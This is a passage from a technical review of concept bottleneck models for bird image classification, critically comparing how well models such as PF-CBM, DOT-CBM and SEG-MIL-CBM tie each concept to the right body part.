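VLG-CBM came last in all four tests even though it learns from a detector's boxes. According to Jeon and colleagues, it uses the boxes only to decide whether a concept is present in the photograph. The label for "red tail" is a single 1 for the whole image, like a human label, so a concept layer can predict it from features of the head. The boxes seem to help with presence, since VLG-CBM's precision is far higher than the label-free CBM's. The two older models also train only linear layers on a frozen network, while LCBM adjusts the whole network. Linear layers can reweight existing features but can't make a feature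 depend on a smaller area.

LCBM's lead is clearest for inclusion and REP, which both reward a large highlighted area, and its areas do appear to be larger. For a box of area 1, the highlighted area $A$ follows from $\text{IoU} = \text{REP}/(A + 1 - \text{REP})$. If we treat the averages as coming from a single photograph, $A$ is about 1.2 for LCBM and 0.7 for the label-free CBM. Roughly 42% of LCBM's highlighted area would then fall inside the box, against 53% for the label-free CBM. On CUB, LCBM may therefore cover more of the part mainly by highlighting more of the bird. The improvement is more convincing on photographs of cars, where mIoU also rose substantially, from 18.2% to 30.4%.

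These three measures are also computed from a Grad-CAM map, and LCBM's training penalty shapes nearly the same map. Deletion is the independent check, and LCBM did best on it too, but its score kept 79% of its value after the named part was removed. The reported ratio and difference imply an average starting score of about 0.85, so a fall to a neutral 0.5 would have left 59%.

Jeon and colleagues didn't black out a different part as a control, so the drop may be partly due to the black rectangle itself. In masking tests by Raman and colleagues, covering a different part changed a label-free CBM's scores almost as much as covering the relevant part.

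GPT-4o influenced the results both by helping to write the concept list and by judging which concepts were present. The researchers told it to be lenient and to lean towards "present" when unsure, which made its answers more consistent. Under these instructions, a greyish brown feather counts as both grey and brown. To check the results without GPT-4o, they repeated the tests on all of CUB with the dataset's own attributes and keypoints. The models ranked in the same order, with inclusion at 59.8% for the label-free CBM, 51.2% for VLG-CBM and 75.8% for LCBM. The label-free CBM's precision was only 23.7%, about half of its precision when GPT-4o was the judge, though the concept list also differed.

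Jeon and colleagues also checked the prototypes directly by taking the ten most similar to the image features at each annotated point. On CUB, at least one of the ten had a phrase naming the annotated part for 66.5% of the points. Ten random prototypes would do nearly as well, with a $1 - (11/12)^{10}$, or 58%, chance of including the right part if the phrases were spread evenly over the twelve parts. The true match rate is somewhat higher than 66.5%, because a phrase such as "solid orange feather" can describe a wing correctly without naming it.

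### Repairs that need human annotations

Kazmierczak and colleagues correct CLIP's scores without retraining it. In the type of CLIP they study, the image vector is largely a sum of contributions from attention heads, the components through which the network gathers information from different patches. The score for phrase $t$ is therefore a sum too:

$$s(x,t) = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{l,h,i}(t) + \epsilon,$$

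where $A_{l,h,i}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ from patch $i$, and $\epsilon$ collects the rest. Using training images in which people had outlined the concepts, they measured how well each head's map overlaps with the outline. Their method, CHILI, smooths the maps, gives more weight to heads that overlap well, and discards the remainder as context.

CHILI raised the AUC for detecting whether a part is visible only slightly on CUB, from 0.485 to 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet the AUC rose from 0.495 to 0.596. Replacing the full score with the corrected one lowered the species accuracy of a CLIP-based CBM on CUB from 65.05% to 64.90%. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already relied mostly on the bird itself. But with an AUC of 0.533, the correction may have changed little, and species accuracy is a poor guide to what the scores mean.

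Selvaraj and colleagues instead add a trainable layer to CLIP and supply concept labels for nine training photographs of each species. For the unlabelled photographs, a contrastive loss makes concept scores more similar between images of the same species and less similar between images of different species. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.4% to 63.5%, and species accuracy from 75.8% to 81.5%.

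This loss rewards the same shortcut as the voted labels. If two birds of one species differ, for example because one has a hidden throat, training still pushes their scores together. The researchers count the lower variation within a species as an improvement, with an average standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.19, but a lookup table that gave every bird of a species the same scores would reach 0. The new layer also averages the image patches before it computes any score, so it loses the location of the evidence.

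In SL-CBM, Zhang and colleagues record where each concept appears in the image. A small layer turns the patch features into one map per concept, and the model combines these maps with the concept scores for the whole image. Additional training losses match the concept scores to human labels and keep the maps sparse. The model produces the maps as part of its prediction, so Grad-CAM isn't needed to generate them afterwards.

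Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM's maps on RIVAL-10, a set of everyday photographs with outlines of 18 attributes such as "horns". They report that SL-CBM's maps match the outlines better than those of the other methods. But for individual concepts, the earlier model of Selvaraj and colleagues had a higher overlap, with an IoU of 17.1% against 16.2%. SL-CBM led by 44.6% to 39.3% on a measure that favours small maps because it divides the overlap by the area of the map alone. The earlier model's maps came from Grad-CAM, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between map-making methods.

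For CUB, the researchers masked each photograph with a map and measured how the probability of the correct species changed, rather than using the keypoints. A map that always kept the head visible could pass this test for "black wing", because the head often identifies the species. Interventions on CUB reduced SL-CBM's species errors and increased those of the two other models. The researchers credit this to SL-CBM's better locality, but its concept accuracy was also much higher (83.7% against 69.4% and 59.2%), which alone may explain the difference.

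Liu and colleagues train directly on outlines of parts. They address both CLIP's poor recognition of parts and the ambiguity of phrases that fit several kinds of object. For example, "streamlined head" can describe a fish or a person, so a person in the background could raise the score of a fish concept. Their Object-Aware CBM (OA-CBM) computes a map for each phrase and smooths it using neighbouring patches and related phrases. It then multiplies the map by an estimated outline of the main object before adding up the evidence.

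For CUB, *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* uses outlines of eight parts in photographs of 70 species. It evaluates the model with and without a given outline of the whole bird, and the version without one is closer to ordinary use. For that version, the paper's slides report an mIoU of 30.9% when the phrase was only the name of a part, compared with 4.7% for a baseline. The model's estimated outline of the whole bird reached 72.1%, so it finds the bird much more reliably than its parts.

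Longer phrases about a part's appearance are harder, and the results depend heavily on the underlying vision-language model. The table gives the mIoU on CUB when no outline is provided, as the harmonic mean of the scores on species the model saw in training and species it didn't.

| Vision-language model | mIoU on part phrases |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.8% |
| CLIP with a large language model as text network | 20.8% |
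| DINOv3 | 29.3% |
| DINO with a large language model as text network | 1.0% |

In the supplement to *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, Liu and colleagues write that using a large language model as the text network makes the DINO version generalise better on these birds. But in their results, plain DINOv3 did better whether or not an outline was given, and the combined version scored only 0.5% on species it hadn't seen.

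The outlines show where a part is in each photograph, but GPT-5 generated the descriptions, and the researchers assigned them to groups of species rather than to individual photographs. California, herring and western gulls, for example, share the description "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts". A model can therefore get a perfect score by finding the body and predicting its colour from the species, even for a young gull whose plumage is still brown.

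## Models that tie each concept to a part

In the patch-local model of Saralajew and colleagues, many scores for wing concepts came from the bird's head, because nothing in training linked those concepts to the wing. Newer models are designed to make that link. Some build information about parts into the training loss or the architecture, and others divide the image into regions before scoring any concept.

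### Prototypes with three alignment losses

Alongside the concept trustworthiness score, the average hit rate of boxes around the maps' peaks, Huang and colleagues proposed a part-prototype CBM that replaces average pooling with 2,000 prototypes. Prototype $j$ has a similarity map $l_j$ over the cells of the last feature map, and its activation $a_j$ is the highest value in that map. Apart from a constant, the logit of concept $c$ is a weighted sum of the activations:

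$$a_j(x) = \max_{u,v}\, l_j(u,v), \qquad \ell_c = \sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{cj}\, a_j(x).$$

The concept's localization map $l_c$ is the average of the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept.

This map shows the right place only if each cell describes the image region beneath it and the ten prototypes match the named part. Huang and colleagues added three losses to encourage this. Cross-layer alignment (CLA) compares the last feature map $z_d$ with a shallow one $z_s$, which stays closer to the pixels:

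$$L_{\mathrm{CLA}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big\lVert \phi(z_d^{(e)}) - \phi(z_s^{(e)})\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ lists the similarities between all pairs of positions, and $e$ is the width of the window that counts as one position. With $E = 2$, the loss compares single cells and 2 × 2 windows. Cross-image alignment (CIA) flips or rotates the photograph and penalises any difference between the new feature map and the old one after the same flip or rotation:

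$$L_{\mathrm{CIA}} = \big\lVert f(\mathrm{Aug}(x)) - \mathrm{Aug}(f(x))\big\rVert^2.$$

Prediction alignment (PA) uses a list of which concepts share a part. Write $\mathcal{C}_1, \dots, \mathcal{C}_T$ for these groups and $k_c$ for the centre of the map $l_c$, which is the average position weighted by the map's values. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{PA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{\substack{c,c' \in \mathcal{C}_i \\ c \ne c'}} \lVert k_c - k_{c'}\rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i \ne j}\ \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i,\, c' \in \mathcal{C}_j} \lVert k_c - k_{c'}\rVert^2.$$

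The first sum pulls the maps for "white throat" and "grey throat" together, and the second pushes throat maps away from belly maps.

The table gives the trustworthiness scores as Huang and colleagues added the losses one by one, and the species accuracy of the final model, all in percent.

| Backbone | Prototypes only | + CLA | + PA | + CIA | Species accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
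| ResNet18 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| ResNet34 | 43.2 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| ResNet152 | 47.2 | 50.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.9 | 49.6 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 45.1 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| DeiT-Ti | 34.7 | 36.5 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| DeiT-S | 34.5 | 37.4 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Swin-S | 30.2 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

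The final scores run from 42.4 to 70.5, on average 40 points above the standard CBM. About 22 of those points come from the switch to prototypes, and may partly reflect the different way of making maps. The other 18 come from the three losses and are safer evidence, because the models with and without the losses make their maps in the same way. The transformers' final scores are still close to the 41% or so that a model could get by always pointing at the middle of the head.

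### Whether the score follows the map

Prediction alignment raised the trustworthiness score by 10 points on average, more than the other two losses together. Huang and colleagues used no annotations of where concepts are, but they did give the model the groups. The loss also acts on the centres of the same maps whose peaks the metric uses.

But $L_{\mathrm{PA}}$ does not specify which part each group of maps should cover. It would be the same if all throat maps moved to the belly and all belly maps to the throat. Only the concept labels can determine this, and the rise in the score means that most groups on the convolutional backbones ended up near the right part.

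It is less clear that the concept scores changed with the maps. Each map uses ten prototypes, while the logit is a weighted sum over all 2,000. Suppose the ten have a weight of 1 each, the other 1,990 have a weight of 0.01 each, and every activation is 1. The ten then contribute 10 to the logit and the rest contribute 19.9. Training could move the ten prototypes' maps to the throat while two thirds of the "white throat" logit came from prototypes that match other parts.

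The other two losses also allow features to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. Suppose the cell over the throat encodes the colour of the crown. Flipping the photograph moves the throat and the crown together, so the flipped feature map matches the feature map of the flipped photograph, and $L_{\mathrm{CIA}}$ is zero. The loss makes features move with the image, but a feature can still encode a distant part of it.

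Huang and colleagues' patch-drop test is more relevant here because it changes the photograph and doesn't use the maps. For each of ten concept groups, they set the pixels of the matching region to zero and measured concept accuracy before and after. The prototype models with and without the three losses were about equally accurate on whole photographs. Zeroing the region markedly reduced the accuracy of the model with the losses, which they take as a sign that more of its concepts depend on the right region.

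The test supports that reading but doesn't establish it, because they didn't remove an unrelated part for comparison. The three losses might have made the model more sensitive to any black patch. Accuracy is also an awkward measure here. If about one label in ten is "present", a perfectly grounded model that answers "absent" whenever the part is missing loses only about 10 points. A much larger fall would mean that the model also reported concepts that weren't there, such as a black throat where the pixels had been set to zero. The test also left out the standard CBM, so it provides no evidence about the 22 points that came with the prototypes.

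### Part queries and a fixed concept-to-part map

Huang and colleagues leave the location of each group for training to discover. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, fixes in advance which part each concept must use. The model, PF-CBM, works as follows:

1. DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer that stays frozen, turns the photograph into features for a 32 × 32 grid of patches.
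2. A small network called the foreground gate gives each patch $n$ a number $g_n$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to lie on the bird.
3. Each of twelve parts has a query, a learned vector that determines how much weight each patch gets.
4. The weighted sum of the patch features becomes the part's token, a single vector.
5. A fixed table assigns each of 293 attributes to one token. The throat token serves 15 concepts and the tail token 40. The other 19 attributes, which concern size and overall shape, use a separate token for the whole bird.
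6. A linear layer predicts the species from the 312 concept probabilities.

Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the gate above zero, the weight of patch $n$ for part $p$ is

$$A_{pn} \;\propto\; g_n \,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q_p^{\top} k_n}{\sqrt{d}} - \frac{\lVert \varphi_n - \mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}\Big),$$

where $q_p$ is the part's query, $k_n$ is a vector computed from the patch's features, $d$ is their length and $\varphi_n$ is the patch's position on the grid. The last term is a Gaussian position prior. Its mean $\mu_p$ starts at the part's average keypoint position across annotated photographs, and its width $\sigma_p$ starts at 5 patches. A patch 5 steps from the mean keeps 61% of its weight and one 10 steps away keeps 14%, so a strong match can still pull the query across the bird. Training adjusts both the mean and the width.

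When a part is visible in a photograph, an alignment loss penalises the distance between its keypoint and the average position of its attention, $\sum_n A_{pn}\varphi_n$. The concept loss uses the workers' per-image answers, weighted by each worker's certainty. The model trains for ten epochs without the species loss, then jointly for 90 epochs.

### What 27 annotated photographs achieve

Ramachandram measured grounding with pointing accuracy, the share of photograph–part pairs in which the patch with the most attention is within one patch of the keypoint. The patches that count as correct make up less than 1% of the grid, so this test is much stricter than the trustworthiness score. The table gives the results on test photographs, averaged over three runs.

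| Training photographs with keypoints | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

With 27 annotated photographs, pointing accuracy reaches 75% of its final value, or 72% of the final gain over training without the alignment loss. These photographs cover at most 27 of the 200 species, so the queries learn to find parts on species without annotated photographs. In one held-out picture of a white-throated sparrow facing the camera, a pose unusual in the dataset, the throat query found the white throat.

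Ramachandram writes in the abstract that species accuracy stays within a point of a fully supervised baseline even without keypoints. The results don't quite support this, since the baseline reached 88.95% and the model without alignment reached 86.4%. The claim is correct when keypoints from at least 27 photographs are used. Even the result without keypoints may benefit from some, because the prior's starting positions come from annotated photographs. A run without the prior or any keypoints reached 84.3% species accuracy and pointed correctly in only 2.9% of cases.

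In these runs, the concept scores also depended little on where the queries pointed. The average concept AUC was 73.0% at a pointing accuracy of 2.9%, 73.3% at 8.0% and 75.7% at 70.4%. If the throat query had to locate the throat to judge its colour, the AUC should have been much lower when queries pointed to the wrong place more than nine times out of ten.

The same conclusion follows from the queries' failure to settle on their parts without help. A likelier explanation than the one Ramachandram gives is that other patches predicted a part's labels nearly as well as the part's own patches did. Either the labels for different parts are too closely correlated, or a patch on the belly, for example, already contains information about the throat. Ramachandram attributes the failure to a symmetry in which any reassignment of queries to parts gives the same concept loss, so nothing in training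 sends one query to the beak and another to the tail. But the fixed table already breaks that symmetry, because only throat labels train the throat query. If the throat's patches had predicted those labels much better than other patches, training should have drawn the query there.

### What the fixed map guarantees

Each concept copies its part's token, so changing any other token does not change the concept's score. Ramachandram calls this grounding "a structural guarantee". The guarantee covers the step from token to concept, but the token itself can contain evidence from anywhere on the bird.

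One way information from outside a part can reach its concept's score is through the attention weights. The throat query gives some weight to every patch, and pointing accuracy checks only the patch with the highest weight. Even with all keypoints, that patch is in the wrong place in about 30% of cases.

The transformer can also mix information across parts, because each layer updates a patch's features with information from the other patches. The queries choose among the patches only after DINOv3 has run all of its layers, so the patch over the throat may already encode the crown or the species. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) calls this order late masking. It proposes early masking instead, in which a first stage selects the regions and a second stage blocks attention to and from all other patches in every layer. A PF-CBM with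 early masking would need a separate pass through the transformer for each of the twelve parts. The present model takes little compute to train because it computes the features once and stores them.

Freezing DINOv3 helps a little. Its features can't adapt to the concept labels, so training on birds can't make the backbone spread species information to every patch. But the layers on top can still use any species information the features already contain.

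Removing a part from the photograph would show how much of this matters, but Ramachandram does not report such a test. In the paper's interventions, correcting all concepts of one part changes the species prediction through that part alone. This must happen in any model with a linear label predictor, and the interventions leave the image unchanged. The patch-dropping test of Jain and colleagues would suit this model if the patches are dropped before DINOv3 runs.

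### Transport plans and red circles

The fixed table forces a choice of part for every concept. DOT-CBM, which Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, lets training find the match between patches and concepts, but limits how much each can contribute. It treats the match as a transport problem. Each patch $i$ has a supply $\theta_i$, each concept $j$ has a demand $\gamma_j$, and the plan $q_{ij}$ moves the supply to the concepts at the lowest total cost,

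$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\, d_{ij} - \varepsilon H(q) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j q_{ij} = \theta_i,\ \ \sum_i q_{ij} = \gamma_j.$$

The cost $d_{ij}$ is 1 minus the cosine between the patch and the concept's text vector, and the entropy term $\varepsilon H(q)$ keeps the plan smooth. Patches that stand out from the background get a larger supply, and concepts that often occur with others get a smaller demand. The plan's column for "white throat" is that concept's localization map. Since the plan must meet every concept's demand, even a concept absent from the photograph gets a map.

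To test the maps, Xie and colleagues drew a box around each map's strongest area and compared it with the part's true box. On CUB, DOT-CBM reached an average precision of 53.5%, against 27.0% for a standard CBM and 45.2% for the best earlier model. The other models' maps came from Grad-CAM, so this comparison has the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' comparison. An ablation by Xie and colleagues avoids this weakness. They replaced the transport plan with a plain dot product and left out the priors and the losses that separate features, and the maps' overlap with the parts fell from 0.66 to 0.41.

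The relation between the map and the score is less clear. The published formula for the score is $\sigma(1 - \min_i q_{ij} d_{ij})$, where the minimum is over a photograph's 18 × 18 = 324 patches. The smallest of the 324 products can't exceed their average, which is at most $2\gamma_j/324$, or about 0.006 if no demand exceeds 1. Every concept score would then lie between 0.730 and 0.731, so the trained model must rescale these values in some way that the formula omits. The minimum also tends to fall on a patch to which the plan assigns almost nothing, so the patch that sets the score may not be one the map highlights.

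DOT-CBM also did well when Xie and colleagues gave most training photographs of each species a background of the same colour and then changed the colours at test time. It classified 49.7% of the birds correctly, against 27.7% for the standard CBM. Without the priors it reached 36.9%, so much of the gain comes from favouring the foreground. Like other background tests, this one doesn't check which part of the bird the model uses.

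Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, constrain the values in each grid cell. Their model, SALF-CBM, learns from CLIP without human labels. They copy each training photograph once for every position in a 7 × 7 grid, draw a red circle around that position, and use CLIP to compare each copy with every concept phrase. A layer on top of the backbone then learns to reproduce these similarities as one map per concept, and the label predictor receives the pooled maps.

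If the pooling is an average, the forward computation is the same as in a standard CBM, because averaging the features before or after a linear layer gives the same scores. The maps would then be the exact contributions that Grad-CAM computes in such a model before it removes negative values. The difference is the training target, which now varies from cell to cell. The target's quality depends on whether CLIP's scores reflect only the circled area, which is doubtful because the rest of the bird remains visible and CLIP's scores for parts mostly reflect the class.

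Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on whole objects, not parts. With object names as the phrases, the maps for 4,276 ImageNet photographs matched the objects' outlines better than Grad-CAM's did, with an overlap of 58.3% against 53.3%. In a study with 25 participants, the photographs that most activated a SALF-CBM concept were also judged to fit its name better than the photographs for an ordinary network's neurons. Because that study tested meaning at the level of the image, a "white throat" concept that responds to white-throated sparrows could pass it.

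### Cutting the photograph before scoring

Early masking is possible when a separate model finds the regions first. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, do this in SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP picks phrases that fit the photograph, Grounding DINO draws boxes for them, and a segmentation model called SAM turns the boxes into outlines. The backbone then processes each cut-out segment separately, so a segment's concept activations can't contain information about pixels outside it. The score for a species is a sum over segments,

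$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{iy}\, g_{iy},$$

where $g_{iy}$ is the evidence for species $y$ from the concepts in segment $i$, and $\alpha_{iy}$ is the segment's attention weight.

A user can trace exactly how much each segment contributed. But any concept can be active in any segment, and a segment may contain the whole bird, in which case the score for "white throat" can still depend on the crown.

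Eisenberg and colleagues tested the ranking of segments by importance on 3,000 CUB photographs. Removing the five most important segments changed the predicted species in 22.2% of photographs, compared with 15.7% for random segments of the same area. They removed a segment by setting its feature vector to zero, so the same pixels could remain in an overlapping segment. This may be why most predictions did not change. The test did not measure whether a concept depends on its part.

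The evidence for the concepts is weaker. In a test with CUB's part annotations, the model localized about as well as CLIP's ranking of the segments (56.0% against 55.9%). Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this similarity to the pretrained models that propose the segments. When they matched the model's concepts to CUB attributes, its top-ranked concepts agreed with the labels only slightly better than those of a control that ignored concept contributions. Average precision was 18.4% for the model, 17.1% for the control and 11.2% for random attributes.

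*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines early masking with prototypes that a person can look at. Its model, PGCM, matches each segmented part with the most similar learned prototype and copies that prototype's concepts from a table, which lists a picture and a set of concepts for each prototype. Halfway through training, the nearest real image part replaces each prototype. The model recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't hold information that the picture lacks. Concept values are 0 or 1, so information can't leak through decimals.

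This design gives the strongest guarantee of the six, because the model blacks out everything outside a part before scoring it. On CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues skip segmentation and treat the whole photograph as one part. Each row then pairs a picture of an entire bird with a list of concepts. This resembles the lookup table that the voted labels reward, except that a user can read it. They found that correcting one concept on CUB often corrected others too, because it rules out prototypes that conflict with the correction. This helps users identify birds, but it also means that correcting a throat concept can change the score for a tail concept.

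The advantage of a readable table was clearest on images of coloured digits. When a model was trained on deliberately wrong labels, some of its prototypes showed one digit but listed another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Nobody has tried the same repair on bird parts, where an error such as labelling a shaded white throat "grey" would be harder to see.

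### The cost in accuracy and annotation

The table compares the designs by the location information they need and how accurately they identify species on CUB. The models use different backbones and training procedures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Source of location information | Species accuracy | Reference in the same experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-prototype CBM | list of concepts that share a part | 78.6–83.7% | ordinary networks, 78.8–83.4% |
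| PF-CBM | concept-to-part table, keypoints on 27 photographs | 88.5% | PF-CBM with all boxes and keypoints, 88.95% |
| DOT-CBM | saliency map from a pretrained network | 85.4% | standard CBM, 78.3% |
| SALF-CBM | CLIP on circled photographs | 74.4% | ordinary network with a sparse last layer, 76.0% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | pretrained detector and segmenter | 77.4% | linear classifier on CLIP features, 81.0% |
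| PGCM | none on CUB | 63.4% | ordinary network, 64.5% |

Part annotation takes little work. PF-CBM needs at most 324 part positions, marked on 27 photographs, while its concept loss uses about 1.7 million attribute labels (312 for each of 5,394 photographs). A concept-to-part table takes even less work, because the concept's name usually includes the part.

The designs in the table lost only a few points of accuracy, while the small-patch models of Saralajew and colleagues lost far more. The designs in the table therefore probably removed less evidence from outside each part, though the larger loss may be partly due to the small-patch models' weaker features.

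Ramachandram compares joint training with sequential training, in which the species loss does not affect the concept scores. Sequential training lowers species accuracy from 89.0% to 77.1%, but it makes the concept scores much better calibrated, reducing the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency from 0.221 to 0.020. When Ramachandram corrupted half of the concepts at random, the sequential model's accuracy collapsed, while the joint model's barely changed. The joint model therefore seems to store species information across many scores, beyond what the attributes express. Ramachandram's claim that grounding is "nearly free" in terms of accuracy thus holds for a joint model whose concept probabilities are unreliable. Sequential training also lowered pointing accuracy from 70.8% to 64.2%, so a user has to choose between better-calibrated probabilities and better-placed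 attention.

Even with sequential training, PF-CBM identifies species more accurately than the attributes alone would suggest. With the usual 112 concepts, it reached 69.7%, well above the 37.5% that the workers' own answers support. The patch-local model of Saralajew and colleagues reached only 25.2% after training on such answers. As with other CBMs, part of the extra accuracy may be legitimate, and DINOv3's features are far stronger than those of a small-patch network. But a throat token that contains information about the whole bird would produce the same extra accuracy.
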